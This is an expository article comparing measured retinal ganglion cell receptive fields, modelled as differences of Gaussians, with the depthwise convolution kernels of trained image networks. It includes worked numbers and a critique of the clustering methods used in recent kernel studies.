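# Retinal difference-of-Gaussians receptive fields as a standard for interpreting the filters of artificial vision networks

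## What receptive fields, filters and differences of Gaussians are

A difference of Gaussians (DoG) is a narrow bell curve minus a broader one. Neuroscientists use it to describe how a retinal ganglion cell, a nerve cell at the back of the eye, weighs the light that falls on different points of the retina. In *Neural Echos*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) reported that many of the filters in some trained image-recognition networks look like DoGs, and researchers have since used the retinal model to interpret those filters. Judging that work requires knowing what the biologists measured, what a filter in a network does, and how similar the two are.

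### The receptive field, from frog to cat

Rods and cones turn light into nerve signals and pass them through intermediate cells to the ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina. The long fibers of the ganglion cells form the optic nerve, which carries their impulses to the brain. A human retina has roughly a hundred million rods and cones but only about one million ganglion cells, so each ganglion cell pools signals from many receptors. Roska and Meister (2014) put the number of ganglion cell types at about 20, with the cells of each type together covering the whole retina.

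Haldan Keffer Hartline found a way to record from one of these fibers at a time. The optic nerve of a frog was hopeless to dissect, but, as Hartline recalled in his 1967 Nobel lecture, the same fibers are spread in a thin layer over the inner surface of the retina. He cut open an excised eye, lifted a small bundle of fibers, split it until only one remained active, and then searched the retina with a spot of light 50 micrometers across. The fiber responded only when the light fell on one patch of the retina. Hartline called this patch the fiber's receptive field in papers of 1938 and 1940, which his colleague Ratliff reprinted in *Studies on Excitation and Inhibition in the Retina* (1974).

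In frogs and alligators the patch was about a millimeter across, far wider than any single rod or cone. Sensitivity peaked in the middle and fell toward the edge. About 20% of fibers kept firing for as long as the light stayed on, about 50% gave one burst when it came on and another when it went off, and about 30% fired only when it went off. With possible rare exceptions, each fiber showed the same firing pattern wherever in its field the light fell.

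That last result did not hold in the cat. Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, left the eye in place and touched the retina from inside with a fine electrode. A spot of light 0.2 mm wide, close to the electrode tip, made the ganglion cell fire while the light was on. Half a millimeter away, the same spot made the cell fire only after the light went off. At positions in between, the cell fired both during the light and after it. Every field Kuffler described had a center with one kind of response and a surround with the opposite kind. Light in the center makes an on-center cell fire, and light in the surround inhibits it; an off-center cell does the reverse. Changing the lighting never turned one type into the other.

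Kuffler also lit both regions at once. A spot in the center of one cell's field gave a vigorous "on" response, and a second spot 0.6 mm away gave an "off" response. When he flashed them together, the "off" response vanished and the "on" response shrank slightly. When he made the surround spot brighter and the central one dimmer, the "off" response dominated. The two regions therefore oppose each other, and the cell's output depends on the balance between them. Kuffler thought this should help an animal perceive contrast and fine detail, since a tiny shift of the image can change the balance, but he acknowledged that going from single cells to perception was speculative.

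The receptive fields were usually 1 to 2 mm wide, and many were less regular than the textbook drawing of a disc inside a ring. Under a bright background the surround faded, and some cells then seemed to have only a center. Kuffler suspected that even the frog's cells differed from these only in degree. Hartline had noticed that a large patch of light sometimes produced a weaker response than a smaller one, and had compared this to overloading the cell. Kuffler thought it might be a sign of an inhibitory surround. Three decades later, Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1984) still credited Kuffler's recordings with most of the basic concepts of how ganglion cells behave. Mapping with spots is still widely used, according to Nelson in *Visual Responses of Ganglion Cells*.

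Hartline used the term "receptive field" for a region. Kuffler extended it to include areas that only inhibit the cell, and later modelers gave each point a weight, positive if light there raises the firing rate and negative if it lowers the rate. In this modern sense, a receptive field is the region of the image that affects a unit's response, together with the weight of each point in it.

### Convolution, worked through once

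Convolutional neural networks, long the standard kind of network for images, also compute with grids of weights. A kernel, or filter, is a small grid of numbers that the network learns in training. A convolution lays the kernel over one part of its input, multiplies each weight by the value underneath, adds up the products, writes down the sum, and moves on by one step. Here is a 3×3 kernel with a positive center and a negative surround:

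```
-1  -1  -1
-1   8  -1
-1  -1  -1
```

On a patch where every pixel has brightness 10, the center contributes 8 × 10 = 80 and the eight neighbors together contribute −80, so the output is 0. The output would also be 0 at any other uniform brightness.

Now suppose the image has a vertical edge, where brightness jumps from 10 on the left to 50 on the right. When the kernel is centered on the last dark column, the center contributes 8 × 10 = 80, and three of the neighbors lie on the bright side. The neighbors add up to 5 × 10 + 3 × 50 = 200, so the output is 80 − 200 = −120. One step to the right, the center contributes 8 × 50 = 400, the neighbors add up to 3 × 10 + 5 × 50 = 280, and the output is +120. Both outputs depend only on the size of the jump in brightness, so adding the same amount to every pixel would not change them.

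| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output, center weight 8 | 0 | 0 | −120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, center weight 9 | 10 | 10 | −110 | 170 | 50 | 50 |

In the bottom row, the center weight is 9, so the weights add up to 1. The output is the original image plus the edge signal, which gives a sharpened image. The sum of a kernel's weights, called its total weight, determines its response to a uniform input. Two kernels can look nearly identical in a picture but have different total weights.

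### Regular, depthwise and pointwise convolution

A color image consists of three grids, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. The layers inside a network may have hundreds of channels, and the meaning of a kernel depends on how the network handles them.

In a regular convolution, every output channel depends on every input channel. With C input channels, C output channels and k×k kernels, each output channel needs C kernels, which makes k²C² weights in total. A depthwise convolution gives each channel its own k×k kernel and doesn't mix channels, so it needs only k²C weights. A pointwise convolution computes weighted sums across the channels at each position, without using neighboring positions, and needs C² weights. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) compares the combined k²C + C² weights of a depthwise and a pointwise convolution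 with the k²C² weights of a regular one. With 7×7 kernels and 96 channels, the pair needs 13,920 weights instead of 451,584.

Engineers adopted the split to save computation, but it also makes the kernels easier to interpret. In a regular convolution, each k×k grid is one term in a sum over all the channels and may mean little without the others. A depthwise kernel, however, describes everything its layer does spatially to its channel. Most of the kernel studies rely on ConvNeXt, a family of networks with 7×7 depthwise kernels, where this separation is especially clean. Each ConvNeXt block applies a depthwise convolution, then a pointwise convolution that increases the number of channels, a nonlinear function, and a second pointwise convolution that reduces the number again. Only the depthwise step combines different positions.

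### Three families of filter

The formula for a difference of Gaussians, which the kernel studies take from work by Rodieck (1965) on ganglion cells, is short. At distance r from the center of the field,

DoG(r) = A·exp(−r²/2σ₁²) − B·exp(−r²/2σ₂²), with σ₂ larger than σ₁.

The first term is the narrow center, with height A and width σ₁, and the second is the broad surround, with height B and width σ₂. When A is larger than B, this is the on-center form, which is positive in the middle and has a negative ring around it. Reversing every sign gives the off-center form. The total weight is 2π(Aσ₁² − Bσ₂²), so the center and surround cancel when Aσ₁² = Bσ₂². As an illustration, if the surround is twice as wide as the center, they cancel when B is a quarter of A. In that case, the function crosses zero at about 1.9σ₁ from the middle. The ring's greatest depth is only about a tenth of the peak's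 height, but the ring balances the center because it covers much more area. The 3×3 kernel above is a crude version of this function.

A Gaussian derivative is a single Gaussian differentiated along some direction. The first derivative has a positive lobe on one side and a negative lobe on the other, and responds to edges perpendicular to the direction of differentiation. The second derivative has three parallel bands of alternating sign and responds to lines. Adding the second derivatives along two perpendicular directions gives the Laplacian of Gaussian, which is round, like the original Gaussian. With its sign reversed, it closely resembles a DoG whose surround is about 1.6 times as wide as its center.

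A Gabor filter is a Gaussian multiplied by a wave, for example exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²)·cos(2πfx), where f sets how close together the stripes are. It looks like a small striped patch that fades at the edges, and it responds to stripes or edges of one orientation and one spacing. Researchers associate Gabor filters with simple cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and not with the retina. Researchers have known since 2012 that the first layers of image networks learn Gabor-like filters, so a resemblance between networks and the visual system is not new in itself. The recent studies are new in reporting filters with the retinal difference-of-Gaussians shape and in showing where in the network they appear.

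Young proposed in 1987 that Gaussian derivatives describe both retinal ganglion cells and cortical simple cells, and later work found that derivatives of DoGs can match the tuning of simple cells at least as well as Gabor filters can (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024, *Unveiling the Unseen*). An elongated, edge-detecting kernel in a network is therefore poor evidence for a retinal comparison, and only the round, center-surround kernels point to ganglion cells in particular.

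### A kernel is not a receptive field

Experimenters measure a ganglion cell's receptive field by recording how light at each point in the image changes the cell's firing. The measurement therefore includes the effects of the several layers of cells between the light and the ganglion cell. In an artificial network, a kernel's weights apply to the kernel's own input. That input is the image only in the first layer, so the kernel and the receptive field coincide only in that layer.

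ConvNeXt's first layer is a patch layer, a regular rather than depthwise convolution that cuts the image into blocks of 4×4 pixels and turns each block into 96 numbers. Babaiee and colleagues left this layer out of their analysis in *Unveiling the Unseen* because it learns the familiar Gabor-like filters and they wanted to study the depthwise layers after it. So none of the ConvNeXt kernels they sorted acts directly on pixels. If a center-surround kernel in the first block sits on a channel that measures vertical stripes, its receptive field in the image is a grid of small striped patches, 28 pixels across, with positive patches in the middle and negative ones around them. The unit responds where the striping is stronger than it is nearby. It may respond very little to a spot of light, the stimulus that defines a ganglion cell's center.

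Kernels in deeper layers differ even more from receptive fields. Nonlinear steps separate a unit from the image, so it no longer has one fixed set of weights on the image. The network also shrinks its grids between stages. By the last stage, one step of the kernel corresponds to 32 pixels, and seven steps span 224 pixels, the full width of a standard input image. A kernel there can still have a perfect center-surround shape, but it compares one region of the scene with the rest of it, in some quantity that the earlier layers computed. *Neural Echos* defines a receptive field as biologists do, as a region of sensory space, and then sets kernels from many layers beside retinal receptive fields. The drawings have similar shapes but different axes.

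### Why use a biological standard, and what it could establish

Past the first layer, the weights of ordinary convolutional networks look like noise, and researchers trying to understand these networks have mostly set the weights aside and studied what makes the units respond. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee and colleagues describe how to interpret deep filter weights as an open question. A known biological filter gives researchers a name for a pattern, a formula to test the pattern against, and a guess at its function, since physiologists already have views on what center-surround cells are for. The filter also predates the networks by decades, so nobody could have tailored it to fit them.

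The name, the formula and the guess need separate support, because "this kernel is like a retinal ganglion cell" can mean quite different things.

A comparison between a network's filters and retinal receptive fields may be a claim about shape. *Neural Echos* makes such a claim when it describes depthwise kernels as "replicating the structural intricacies" of receptive fields in the mammalian retina. Checking this requires only the weights, the difference-of-Gaussians formula and a measure of similarity.

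The comparison may be a claim about function, that the kernel does for the network what the cell does for the eye. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which they added fixed DoG kernels to a network and found that it coped better with changed lighting and noise. They take this to suggest "a profound link" between learned filters and those of mammalian vision. The experiment is evidence about what an added DoG can do for a network, but it can't show what a trained kernel in the tenth layer does, because that depends on the kernel's input and on how later layers use its output.

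It may instead be a claim about origin, that the shape arose in both places for the same reason. Scale-space theory, the mathematical study of images at different levels of blur, offers a possible reason. Its proponents start from properties that any vision system ought to have, such as consistent behavior when the image shifts or changes size, and derive Gaussians and their derivatives as the natural filters for a first layer. Lindeberg and colleagues note that these filters agree qualitatively with recordings from the retina and the visual cortex. On this account, the network and the retina would have similar filters because both are subject to the same constraints, not because the network imitates the retina. However, the derivation covers only the first layer, and Lindeberg and colleagues say that no comparable argument existed to show that higher layers must have such filters. For those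 layers, their evidence is how well the formulas fit the learned filters, which supports a claim about shape but not about origin.

Papers often move from describing a filter's shape to making claims about its origin without saying so. *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) describes eight filters that depthwise networks "inherently converge to". Shapes that keep appearing in different networks must have a cause, and "inherently" is a guess that the cause lies in vision itself. The shapes alone can't rule out other causes, such as the training method, the photographs or the small size of a 7×7 grid.

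## The difference-of-Gaussians model as measured in cat and monkey ganglion cells

A kernel can look just like the textbook disc inside a ring and still be far from the ganglion cells physiologists have measured, so checking whether it has the shape of a retinal receptive field requires that shape in numbers. Kuffler's maps showed where light excites or inhibits a cat's ganglion cell, but not how much weight each point has. From the mid-1960s on, physiologists worked out these weights, first in cats and then in macaques.

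### Two overlapping Gaussians

Rodieck (1965), analyzing how cat ganglion cells respond to various stimuli, assumed that each cell adds up light in two separate pools, one for the center and one for the surround. In both pools, the weight of a point falls off as a Gaussian with distance from the middle of the field. The cell's response depends on the center's sum minus the surround's sum. Schade (1956) had made a similar assumption in work on how well people see striped patterns. Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1966), in *The Contrast Sensitivity of Retinal Ganglion Cells of the Cat*, adopted the idea and gave it the form that later physiologists have mostly used:

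R(r) = Kc·exp(−(r/rc)²) − Ks·exp(−(r/rs)²)

Here R(r) is the weight of a point at distance r from the middle of the receptive field. Kc and Ks are the peak sensitivities of the center and the surround. The characteristic radii rc and rs are the distances at which each Gaussian has dropped to 37% (1/e) of its peak. This is the same function as the DoG with widths σ₁ and σ₂, with rc = √2 σ₁ and rs = √2 σ₂, so the ratio rs/rc equals σ₂/σ₁.

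The surround in this model is a broad, low Gaussian that extends under the center and is highest in the middle. A ring appears only after this Gaussian is subtracted from the narrow center Gaussian, at distances where the narrow one has fallen close to zero and the broad one hasn't.

In this notation, the total weight (the volume under the Gaussian) is πKc·rc² for the center and πKs·rs² for the surround. The surround strength is the surround's volume divided by the center's. At a strength of 1, the two volumes cancel.

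### Do the cells really add up light?

A set of weights can describe a cell only if the cell adds up the light it receives. Enroth-Cugell and Robson tested whether cells do this by recording from single fibers of the optic tract, the continuation of the optic nerve inside the brain, in anesthetized cats. They showed the cats a grating, a pattern of stripes whose brightness varies across the screen as a sine wave. The grating appeared on a uniformly lit screen and disappeared without changing the average brightness.

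If the grating is placed so that one half of the receptive field brightens by exactly as much as the other half darkens, the two changes cancel in a cell that adds them. Some cells, which Enroth-Cugell and Robson named X cells, didn't respond when such a grating appeared or disappeared. The grating positions that gave no response were the same at every contrast and average brightness, which implies that the signals being added are proportional to the light. Other cells, the Y cells, fired bursts both when the grating appeared and when it disappeared, wherever it was placed.

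Drifting gratings also separated X cells from Y cells. An X cell's firing rose and fell as the bars went by, but its average rate didn't change, whereas a Y cell's average rate went up. Of the 128 fibers, 25 came from X cells and 103 from Y cells. Enroth-Cugell and Robson suspected that Y cells have thicker fibers, which some of their electrodes picked up more easily, so the proportions in the retina may be different.

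Kaplan and Shapley (1982), in *X and Y Cells in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus of Macaque Monkeys*, used a similar test to sort cells in the relay station between retina and cortex, and also found both types in monkeys. The division between X and Y cells is less absolute than it first seemed. Enroth-Cugell and Freeman (1987), in *The Receptive-Field Spatial Structure of Cat Retinal Y Cells*, found that Y cells behave almost linearly when the stimulus is a narrow, low-contrast bar.

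X cells are the natural choice for comparison with a kernel because a convolution is exactly linear in its input, though X cells are only partly linear. Their firing rate grew roughly with the square root of the contrast, so the DoG describes the sum that drives the cell rather than its firing rate. The counterpart in a network is the output of the convolution before any nonlinear function.

### Why medium-width stripes work best

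Enroth-Cugell and Robson inferred each X cell's weights from its sensitivity to gratings of different spatial frequencies (stripes per degree of visual angle), rather than mapping the weights point by point. For each frequency, they found the contrast that produced the same small response. The reciprocal of that contrast is the cell's contrast sensitivity at that frequency. Because they held the response constant and varied only the input, the square-root relation didn't affect the measurement.

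In most of these measurements, the experimenter listened to the cell over a loudspeaker and adjusted the contrast until the rhythm of the passing stripes was barely audible. For one cell, the researchers also derived the curve from recorded firing rates, and the two curves agreed well.

If the weights follow a DoG, the sensitivity at spatial frequency f is, apart from a scaling constant,

S(f) = π[Kc·rc²·exp(−(π·rc·f)²) − Ks·rs²·exp(−(π·rs·f)²)]

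The formula follows from the Fourier transform of a Gaussian, which is another Gaussian whose width is inversely proportional to the original's. The narrow center so responds to a wide range of spatial frequencies, while the broad surround responds only to low ones. Subtracting the surround lowers sensitivity to low frequencies and barely changes it at higher ones.

When the stripes are very fine, several bright and dark ones fit inside the center and average out. When they are very broad, one bright stripe covers both center and surround, which then oppose each other. At intermediate widths, a bright stripe can fill the center while the bright and dark stripes in the surround nearly cancel. At f = 0 there are no stripes, and S(0) is the total weight.

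To fit the model, Enroth-Cugell and Robson drew families of these curves on logarithmic axes, slid them over the data points and chose the best match by eye. On such axes, a change in overall size or sensitivity shifts the curve without altering its shape, which depends only on the width ratio rs/rc and the surround strength.

The difference-of-Gaussians model satisfactorily fit all 21 X cells with usable measurements. The center radius rc ranged from 0.14 to 0.88 degrees, and the width ratio from 2.4 to 23, with a median of 5.9. Surround strength varied much less, from 0.73 to 0.98, with a median of 0.92, so the surround did not completely cancel the center in any cell.

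These fits are weaker evidence for Gaussians in particular than they may seem. Enroth-Cugell and Robson wrote that their only justification for assuming Gaussians was that they gave a simple formula and a satisfactory fit. They also assumed perfectly round fields, and reported checking this on one cell, using vertical and horizontal stripes. The fitted values hold for one light level. When they dimmed the light by a factor of about 30,000, the surround's effect disappeared and the center's radius roughly doubled. Models that treat ganglion cells as independent filters also predict responses to natural movies rather poorly, as Warner and Sommer (2020) point out in *A Model for Image Segmentation in Retina*.

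### One cell worked through

Enroth-Cugell and Robson tested cell 68, an on-center X cell, with edges as well as gratings, which makes it a good example. Its center radius was 0.29 degrees, its surround radius 1.6 degrees and its surround strength 0.90. The surround is therefore 5.5 times as wide as the center, but its peak is 3% as high.

If the center's total weight is scaled to 1, the surround's is −0.90. Brightening the whole field by one unit then produces a response of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10.

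For a spot of radius a in the middle of the field, each Gaussian contributes the part of its volume that lies under the spot:

response = [1 − exp(−(a/rc)²)] − 0.90·[1 − exp(−(a/rs)²)]

A formula of the same form describes how parasol cells, a type of primate ganglion cell, respond to spots of different sizes in *Selectivity to approaching motion in retinal inputs to the dorsal visual pathway*. For cell 68 it gives these values:

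| Spot radius (degrees) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Surround | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.29 | −0.71 | −0.90 |
| Response | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The most effective spot has a radius of 0.55 degrees, the distance at which the weights change sign. Light beyond that radius adds only inhibition. A spot just 0.2 degrees across has about the same effect as light over the entire field.

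For an edge, let one side brighten by one unit and the other side darken by one unit. If the middle of the field lies on the bright side, at distance d from the edge, the response is

erf(d/rc) − 0.90·erf(d/rs)

where erf, the error function, is the share of a Gaussian's weight on the bright side minus the share on the dark side. When the edge runs through the middle, the response is 0. It climbs to 0.70 at a distance of 0.4 degrees, then falls to 0.44 at 1 degree and 0.17 at 2 degrees, and finally settles at the uniform-field value of 0.10. With the middle on the dark side, all the signs reverse.

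Cell 68 behaved much like this. An edge through the middle had virtually no effect, and the response changed sign when the edge was on the other side. The cell's sustained firing changed most when the edge was about 0.3 degrees from the middle. Enroth-Cugell and Robson also measured the lowest edge contrast at which the experimenter could hear a change in the firing. Apart from a slight asymmetry, the results followed the curve they had calculated from the grating measurements. This supports the model better than the fits do, because the edge data were not used to choose the parameters, but it comes from only one cell.

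The agreement is less close for the gratings' best spatial frequency. The fitted formula peaks near 0.37 cycles per degree, while the recorded firing rates peak at about 0.5. The formula's peak is broad, though, and its value at 0.5 is still 94% of the maximum. The gratings also drifted faster in the recordings than in the measurements used for the fit.

Cell 68 resembles one of the 3×3 kernels worked through earlier, the sharpening kernel with 9 in the middle and eight weights of −1. After the subtraction, the positive part of the cell's field has a total weight of 0.87 and the negative part −0.77, a ratio of 0.89 in magnitude. The sharpening kernel has the same ratio, which makes it a closer match than the kernel with 8 in the middle.

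### Macaque cells

Most of what physiologists know about these numbers in primates comes from Croner and Kaplan's *Receptive fields of P and M ganglion cells across the primate retina* (1995). P cells, or midget cells, send their signals to the parvocellular layers of the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals to the cortex. M cells, or parasol cells, send theirs to its magnocellular layers. Midget cells greatly outnumber parasol cells near the middle of the retina. *An image-computable spatio-chromatic receptive field model of the midget retinal ganglion cell* (Cottaris, Wandell and Brainard, 2026) puts their share at 80% around the fovea, the small pit of sharpest vision, and at about 95% in its center.

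Croner and Kaplan recorded ganglion cell signals arriving in the geniculate nucleus of anesthetized macaques, from receptive fields up to 40 degrees from the fovea. Centers and surrounds both grew with distance from the fovea, and M cells had center radii about twice those of neighboring P cells. Peak sensitivity was inversely proportional to area, so a cell with a larger center had a lower peak but the same total weight. M cells were on average six times as sensitive to contrast as P cells. Surround strength averaged 0.55 in both types, well below the weakest surround in the cat sample.

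*Spatiotemporal summation of perimetric stimuli in healthy observers* reports an average width ratio of 6.7 in Croner and Kaplan's data and a peak surround sensitivity of 1% of the center's. These figures are only roughly consistent, because 0.01 × 6.7² gives a surround strength of 0.45 instead of 0.55. Rounding could explain the difference, since a peak of 1.2% would give about 0.55.

A different method gave a much smaller surround-to-center ratio. *Receptive fields of primate retinal ganglion cells studied with a novel technique* describes maps of macaque cells near the fovea, made with a field whose two halves alternately brightened and darkened. For cells of the P pathway, center radii were 2 to 4 minutes of arc and surround radii 5 to 8, so a typical surround was only about twice as wide as its center. Blur from the eye's optics could explain much of the centers' size, but it doesn't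 obviously explain the difference in ratios, because Croner and Kaplan's stimuli also passed through the eye.

Other recordings fit Croner and Kaplan's 1995 data better. *In vivo chromatic and spatial tuning of foveolar retinal ganglion cells* found that, after correction for optics and cone size, the radii of cells at the very center of a macaque's fovea lay on a reasonable extension of the 1995 trend.

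Surround strength also depends on the stimulus. Derrington and Lennie (1984) found that the sensitivity curves of macaque geniculate cells changed shape with the speed of flicker, as they would if the surround were less sensitive than the center to fast changes. A faster stimulus would then make the same cell's surround look weaker. Part of the gap between 0.55 in macaques and 0.92 in cats may reflect such differences in method rather than the animals.

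The fitted surround may also differ from the real one. Cottaris and colleagues built a model of human midget cells in which the surround's weights follow the sum of a narrow exponential and a wide one. This profile came from recordings of horizontal cells, the retinal cells that supply most of the surround. They then simulated Croner and Kaplan's experiment, including its blur, and adjusted the weights until a DoG fitted to the simulated responses had parameters close to the published ones. A DoG can therefore fit a cell's responses well even when the surround isn't Gaussian, and Cottaris and colleagues warn that simple DoG models can miss the true surround. This uncertainty affects only the biological side of the comparison, because all of a kernel's weights are available.

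### Where the ratio of 1.6 comes from

Computer vision has its own standard DoG, with a surround 1.6 times as wide as the center. It comes from *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980), in which Marr and Hildreth looked for the best way to find brightness changes in an image.

They first blur the image to remove detail finer than the scale of interest, using a Gaussian because no other function is as compact in both space and frequency. Edges in the blurred image then lie where the second derivative of brightness crosses zero. Taking that derivative in several directions requires several filters, but the Laplacian can replace them with one if brightness varies at most linearly along the edge. Combining the blur with the Laplacian gives the Laplacian of Gaussian filter.

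Marr and Hildreth then asked which DoG best approximates the Laplacian of Gaussian. As the two widths approach each other, the DoG's shape approaches that of the Laplacian of Gaussian, but the two Gaussians nearly cancel and the output becomes very weak. As the widths move apart, the output grows stronger, but the filter responds to a wider band of frequencies. At a width ratio of 1.6, peak sensitivity reaches about 33% of what the center alone would give, and the band is only 1.8 octaves wide at half sensitivity (an octave is a doubling of frequency). Beyond 1.6, the band widens faster. Marr and Hildreth chose 1.6 as the best engineering compromise, without using recordings from cells in the calculation.

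Marr and Hildreth proposed X cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus as a biological counterpart, with a ratio of 1.75 taken from Wilson and Bergen's experiments testing which patterns people can see. All 21 of Enroth-Cugell and Robson's cat cells had larger ratios. Marr and Hildreth knew that the center and surround of retinal X cells were "not quite balanced", and noted that geniculate cells respond less to uniform light than retinal cells do, and sometimes not at all. On that evidence, a filter with zero total weight is a better model of the geniculate nucleus than of the retina.

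The formulas above give the following values for cell 68, for a macaque P cell with Croner and Kaplan's average ratios, and for a balanced DoG with a ratio of 1.6. The center's total weight is 1 in each case.

| | Cat X cell 68 | Average macaque P cell | Balanced DoG, ratio 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width ratio | 5.5 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Surround strength | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Response to a uniform field | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0 |
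| Response to the best spot | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Response to the best edge | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Response to the best grating | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Depth of the ring, relative to the peak | 2% | 1% | 12% |

The average macaque cell responds to uniform light about half as strongly as to its best grating. In the last row, the balanced DoG's ring is about five times as deep as cell 68's, so the engineering filter looks more "center-surround" than the ganglion cell does. A real cell's ring would be hard to see if drawn to scale, so *Spatiotemporal summation of perimetric stimuli in healthy observers* exaggerates the surround in its illustration of a ganglion cell's field.

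### What a kernel would have to match

A kernel that resembles a retinal receptive field in more than outline should agree with the recordings on three numbers:

- The width ratio, from fitting two Gaussians to the weights, should be around 6. Cat X cells range from 2.4 to 23, and macaque P cells average 6.7, although the split-field measurements suggest about 2. A kernel at 1.6 is closer to a Laplacian of Gaussian than to most measured cells.
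- The surround strength should be below 1. It lies between 0.73 and 0.98 in the cat cells and averages 0.55 in macaques.
- The total weight should have the same sign as the center. It comes to between 2% and 27% of the center's weight in the cat cells and about 45% in the average macaque cell. A kernel whose weights sum to zero differs from every cat cell in the sample.

For a complete DoG, the total weight equals the center's weight times one minus the surround strength, so it adds no information to the surround strength. This relation fails on a small grid, which cuts off part of the surround. For example, in a 7×7 kernel with the average macaque ratios and a center whose characteristic radius is one grid step, only about 29% of the surround's weight falls on the grid, so the weights add up to 0.84 instead of 0.45.

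To fit nine-tenths of that surround on the grid, the center's radius would have to shrink to about 0.4 steps. Nearly nine-tenths of the center's weight would then fall on the middle square, and the kernel would be one large number surrounded by small ones of the opposite sign. With Marr and Hildreth's ratio of 1.6 and a center radius of one step, almost the whole surround fits. A 7×7 grid can therefore hold a smooth version of their filter but not of a typical ganglion cell's. A network could still build a wide surround out of several layers, but it would not be visible in any single kernel.

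## Clustering the trained kernels of depthwise networks

Babaiee and colleagues made the retinal claim in two 2024 papers, *Neural Echos* and *Unveiling the Unseen*. They grouped large collections of kernels by similarity and examined what the kernels in each group had in common. They did not fit two Gaussians to individual kernels in either paper, so there is no width ratio or surround strength to compare with the values from cats and macaques. What the groups can establish depends a good deal on how the kernels were sorted.

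### Three groups, chosen in advance

For *Neural Echos*, Babaiee and colleagues used networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Six of the network families use depthwise convolutions, with kernels from 3×3 to 9×9: MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ConvNeXt, ConvNeXtV2, HorNet and ConvMixer. Three older networks with regular convolutions, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet201, served as a contrast.

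In random samples of the depthwise kernels, Babaiee and colleagues noticed that many had their largest weights either in the middle or around it. They then looked for these two kinds with k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means treats each kernel as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, so a 7×7 kernel has 49 dimensions. The user chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm starts with k provisional centers, assigns every kernel to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its kernels, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

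Babaiee and colleagues set the number of clusters, k, to 3 because they expected two center-surround clusters and wanted a third for everything else. In ConvNeXt, ConvNeXtV2, HorNet and ConvMixer, the average kernel of one cluster had high values in the center, that of another had low values there, and that of the third was cluttered. Kernels picked at random from the first two clusters mostly looked like their cluster's average. The 3×3 depthwise kernels of MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet also formed prominent center-surround clusters.

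The clustering suggests that having a high or a low middle is one of the main ways in which depthwise kernels differ. It can't show that there are three natural kinds of kernel, or two, because k-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, even when the data has no clusters. *Neural Echos* calls the result an unbiased confirmation that center-surround patterns are prominent, but it chose the number of groups based on its hypothesis.

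The proportions of the three groups hardly changed with a network's size or the amount of training data, but they differed between versions of ConvNeXt. ConvNeXtV2 had considerably fewer kernels in the leftover group than the original, and it classifies images more accurately (83.0% against 82.1% for the "tiny" size). Babaiee and colleagues read this as a sign that center-surround kernels help performance. But ConvNeXtV2 also has an extra normalization step and a different training procedure, and either could have raised the accuracy regardless of the kernels' shape.

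### What scaling to 0–1 removes

Before running k-means, Babaiee and colleagues rescaled each kernel so that its smallest weight became 0 and its largest became 1. Every weight w turns into (w − min)/(max − min). This keeps kernels with large weights from dominating the clustering, but it also erases the sign of the weights. Here are four 3×3 kernels, each with one middle weight and eight equal outer weights:

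| Middle weight | Each outer weight | What the kernel does | Middle and outer weights after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1 | responds to edges, ignores uniform light | 1 and 0 |
| 9 | −1 | sharpens the image | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 | copies the image | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 1 | blurs the image | 1 and 0 |

The kernels that start with 8 and 9 have a center and an opposing surround. The copying kernel has no surround, and the blurring kernel has a surround with the same sign as its center. After scaling, all four are identical, so k-means must put them in the same group. The kernels in the group that *Neural Echos* compares to excitatory-center receptive fields therefore have their highest weights in the middle, but they may lack the opposing surround that Kuffler's cells had. Checking for one requires the raw weights.

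Lindeberg and colleagues, including Babaiee and Kiasari, give the best available reason not to worry about this. They regard a kernel's overall scale and its base level (a constant added to every weight) as inessential because later parts of the network can compensate for both. This seems right for scale, since doubling a kernel and halving the weights that use its output mostly cancel out.

The network's bias terms, which add a constant to a unit's input, can't in general absorb the base level, contrary to the argument for it. Adding a constant to every weight adds a multiple of the local sum of the input, which varies from place to place, whereas a bias term is the same everywhere. For example, on uniform patches of brightness 10 and 50, the copying kernel gives 10 and 50, while the edge kernel gives 0 for both. No bias term can turn one pair of outputs into the other. Another channel could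 supply the local average for a later layer to subtract, but then the two channels would perform the center-surround computation together, and it would not be visible in the kernel alone.

### Why only depthwise kernels show the patterns

Babaiee and colleagues saw no repeating patterns in the regular kernels of VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet201. One of the three groups from ResNet50 had a center-surround average, but its individual kernels had no recognizable shape. Averaging removes whatever the kernels in a group don't share, so a faint tendency common to thousands of noisy kernels can produce a clear pattern. The depthwise groups don't have this problem, because their individual kernels have the shape too.

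Kernel size can't fully explain the difference, because 3×3 depthwise kernels show the patterns and 3×3 regular kernels don't. A likelier explanation is that the two kinds of kernel have different roles. If a regular layer did the work of a pointwise convolution, a depthwise one and another pointwise one in a single step, each of its kernels would be a weighted sum of many depthwise kernels. A sum of fifty clean center-surround and edge kernels in arbitrary proportions may have no recognizable pattern. So ResNet50 could be doing a lot of center-surround filtering that isn't visible in its individual kernels.

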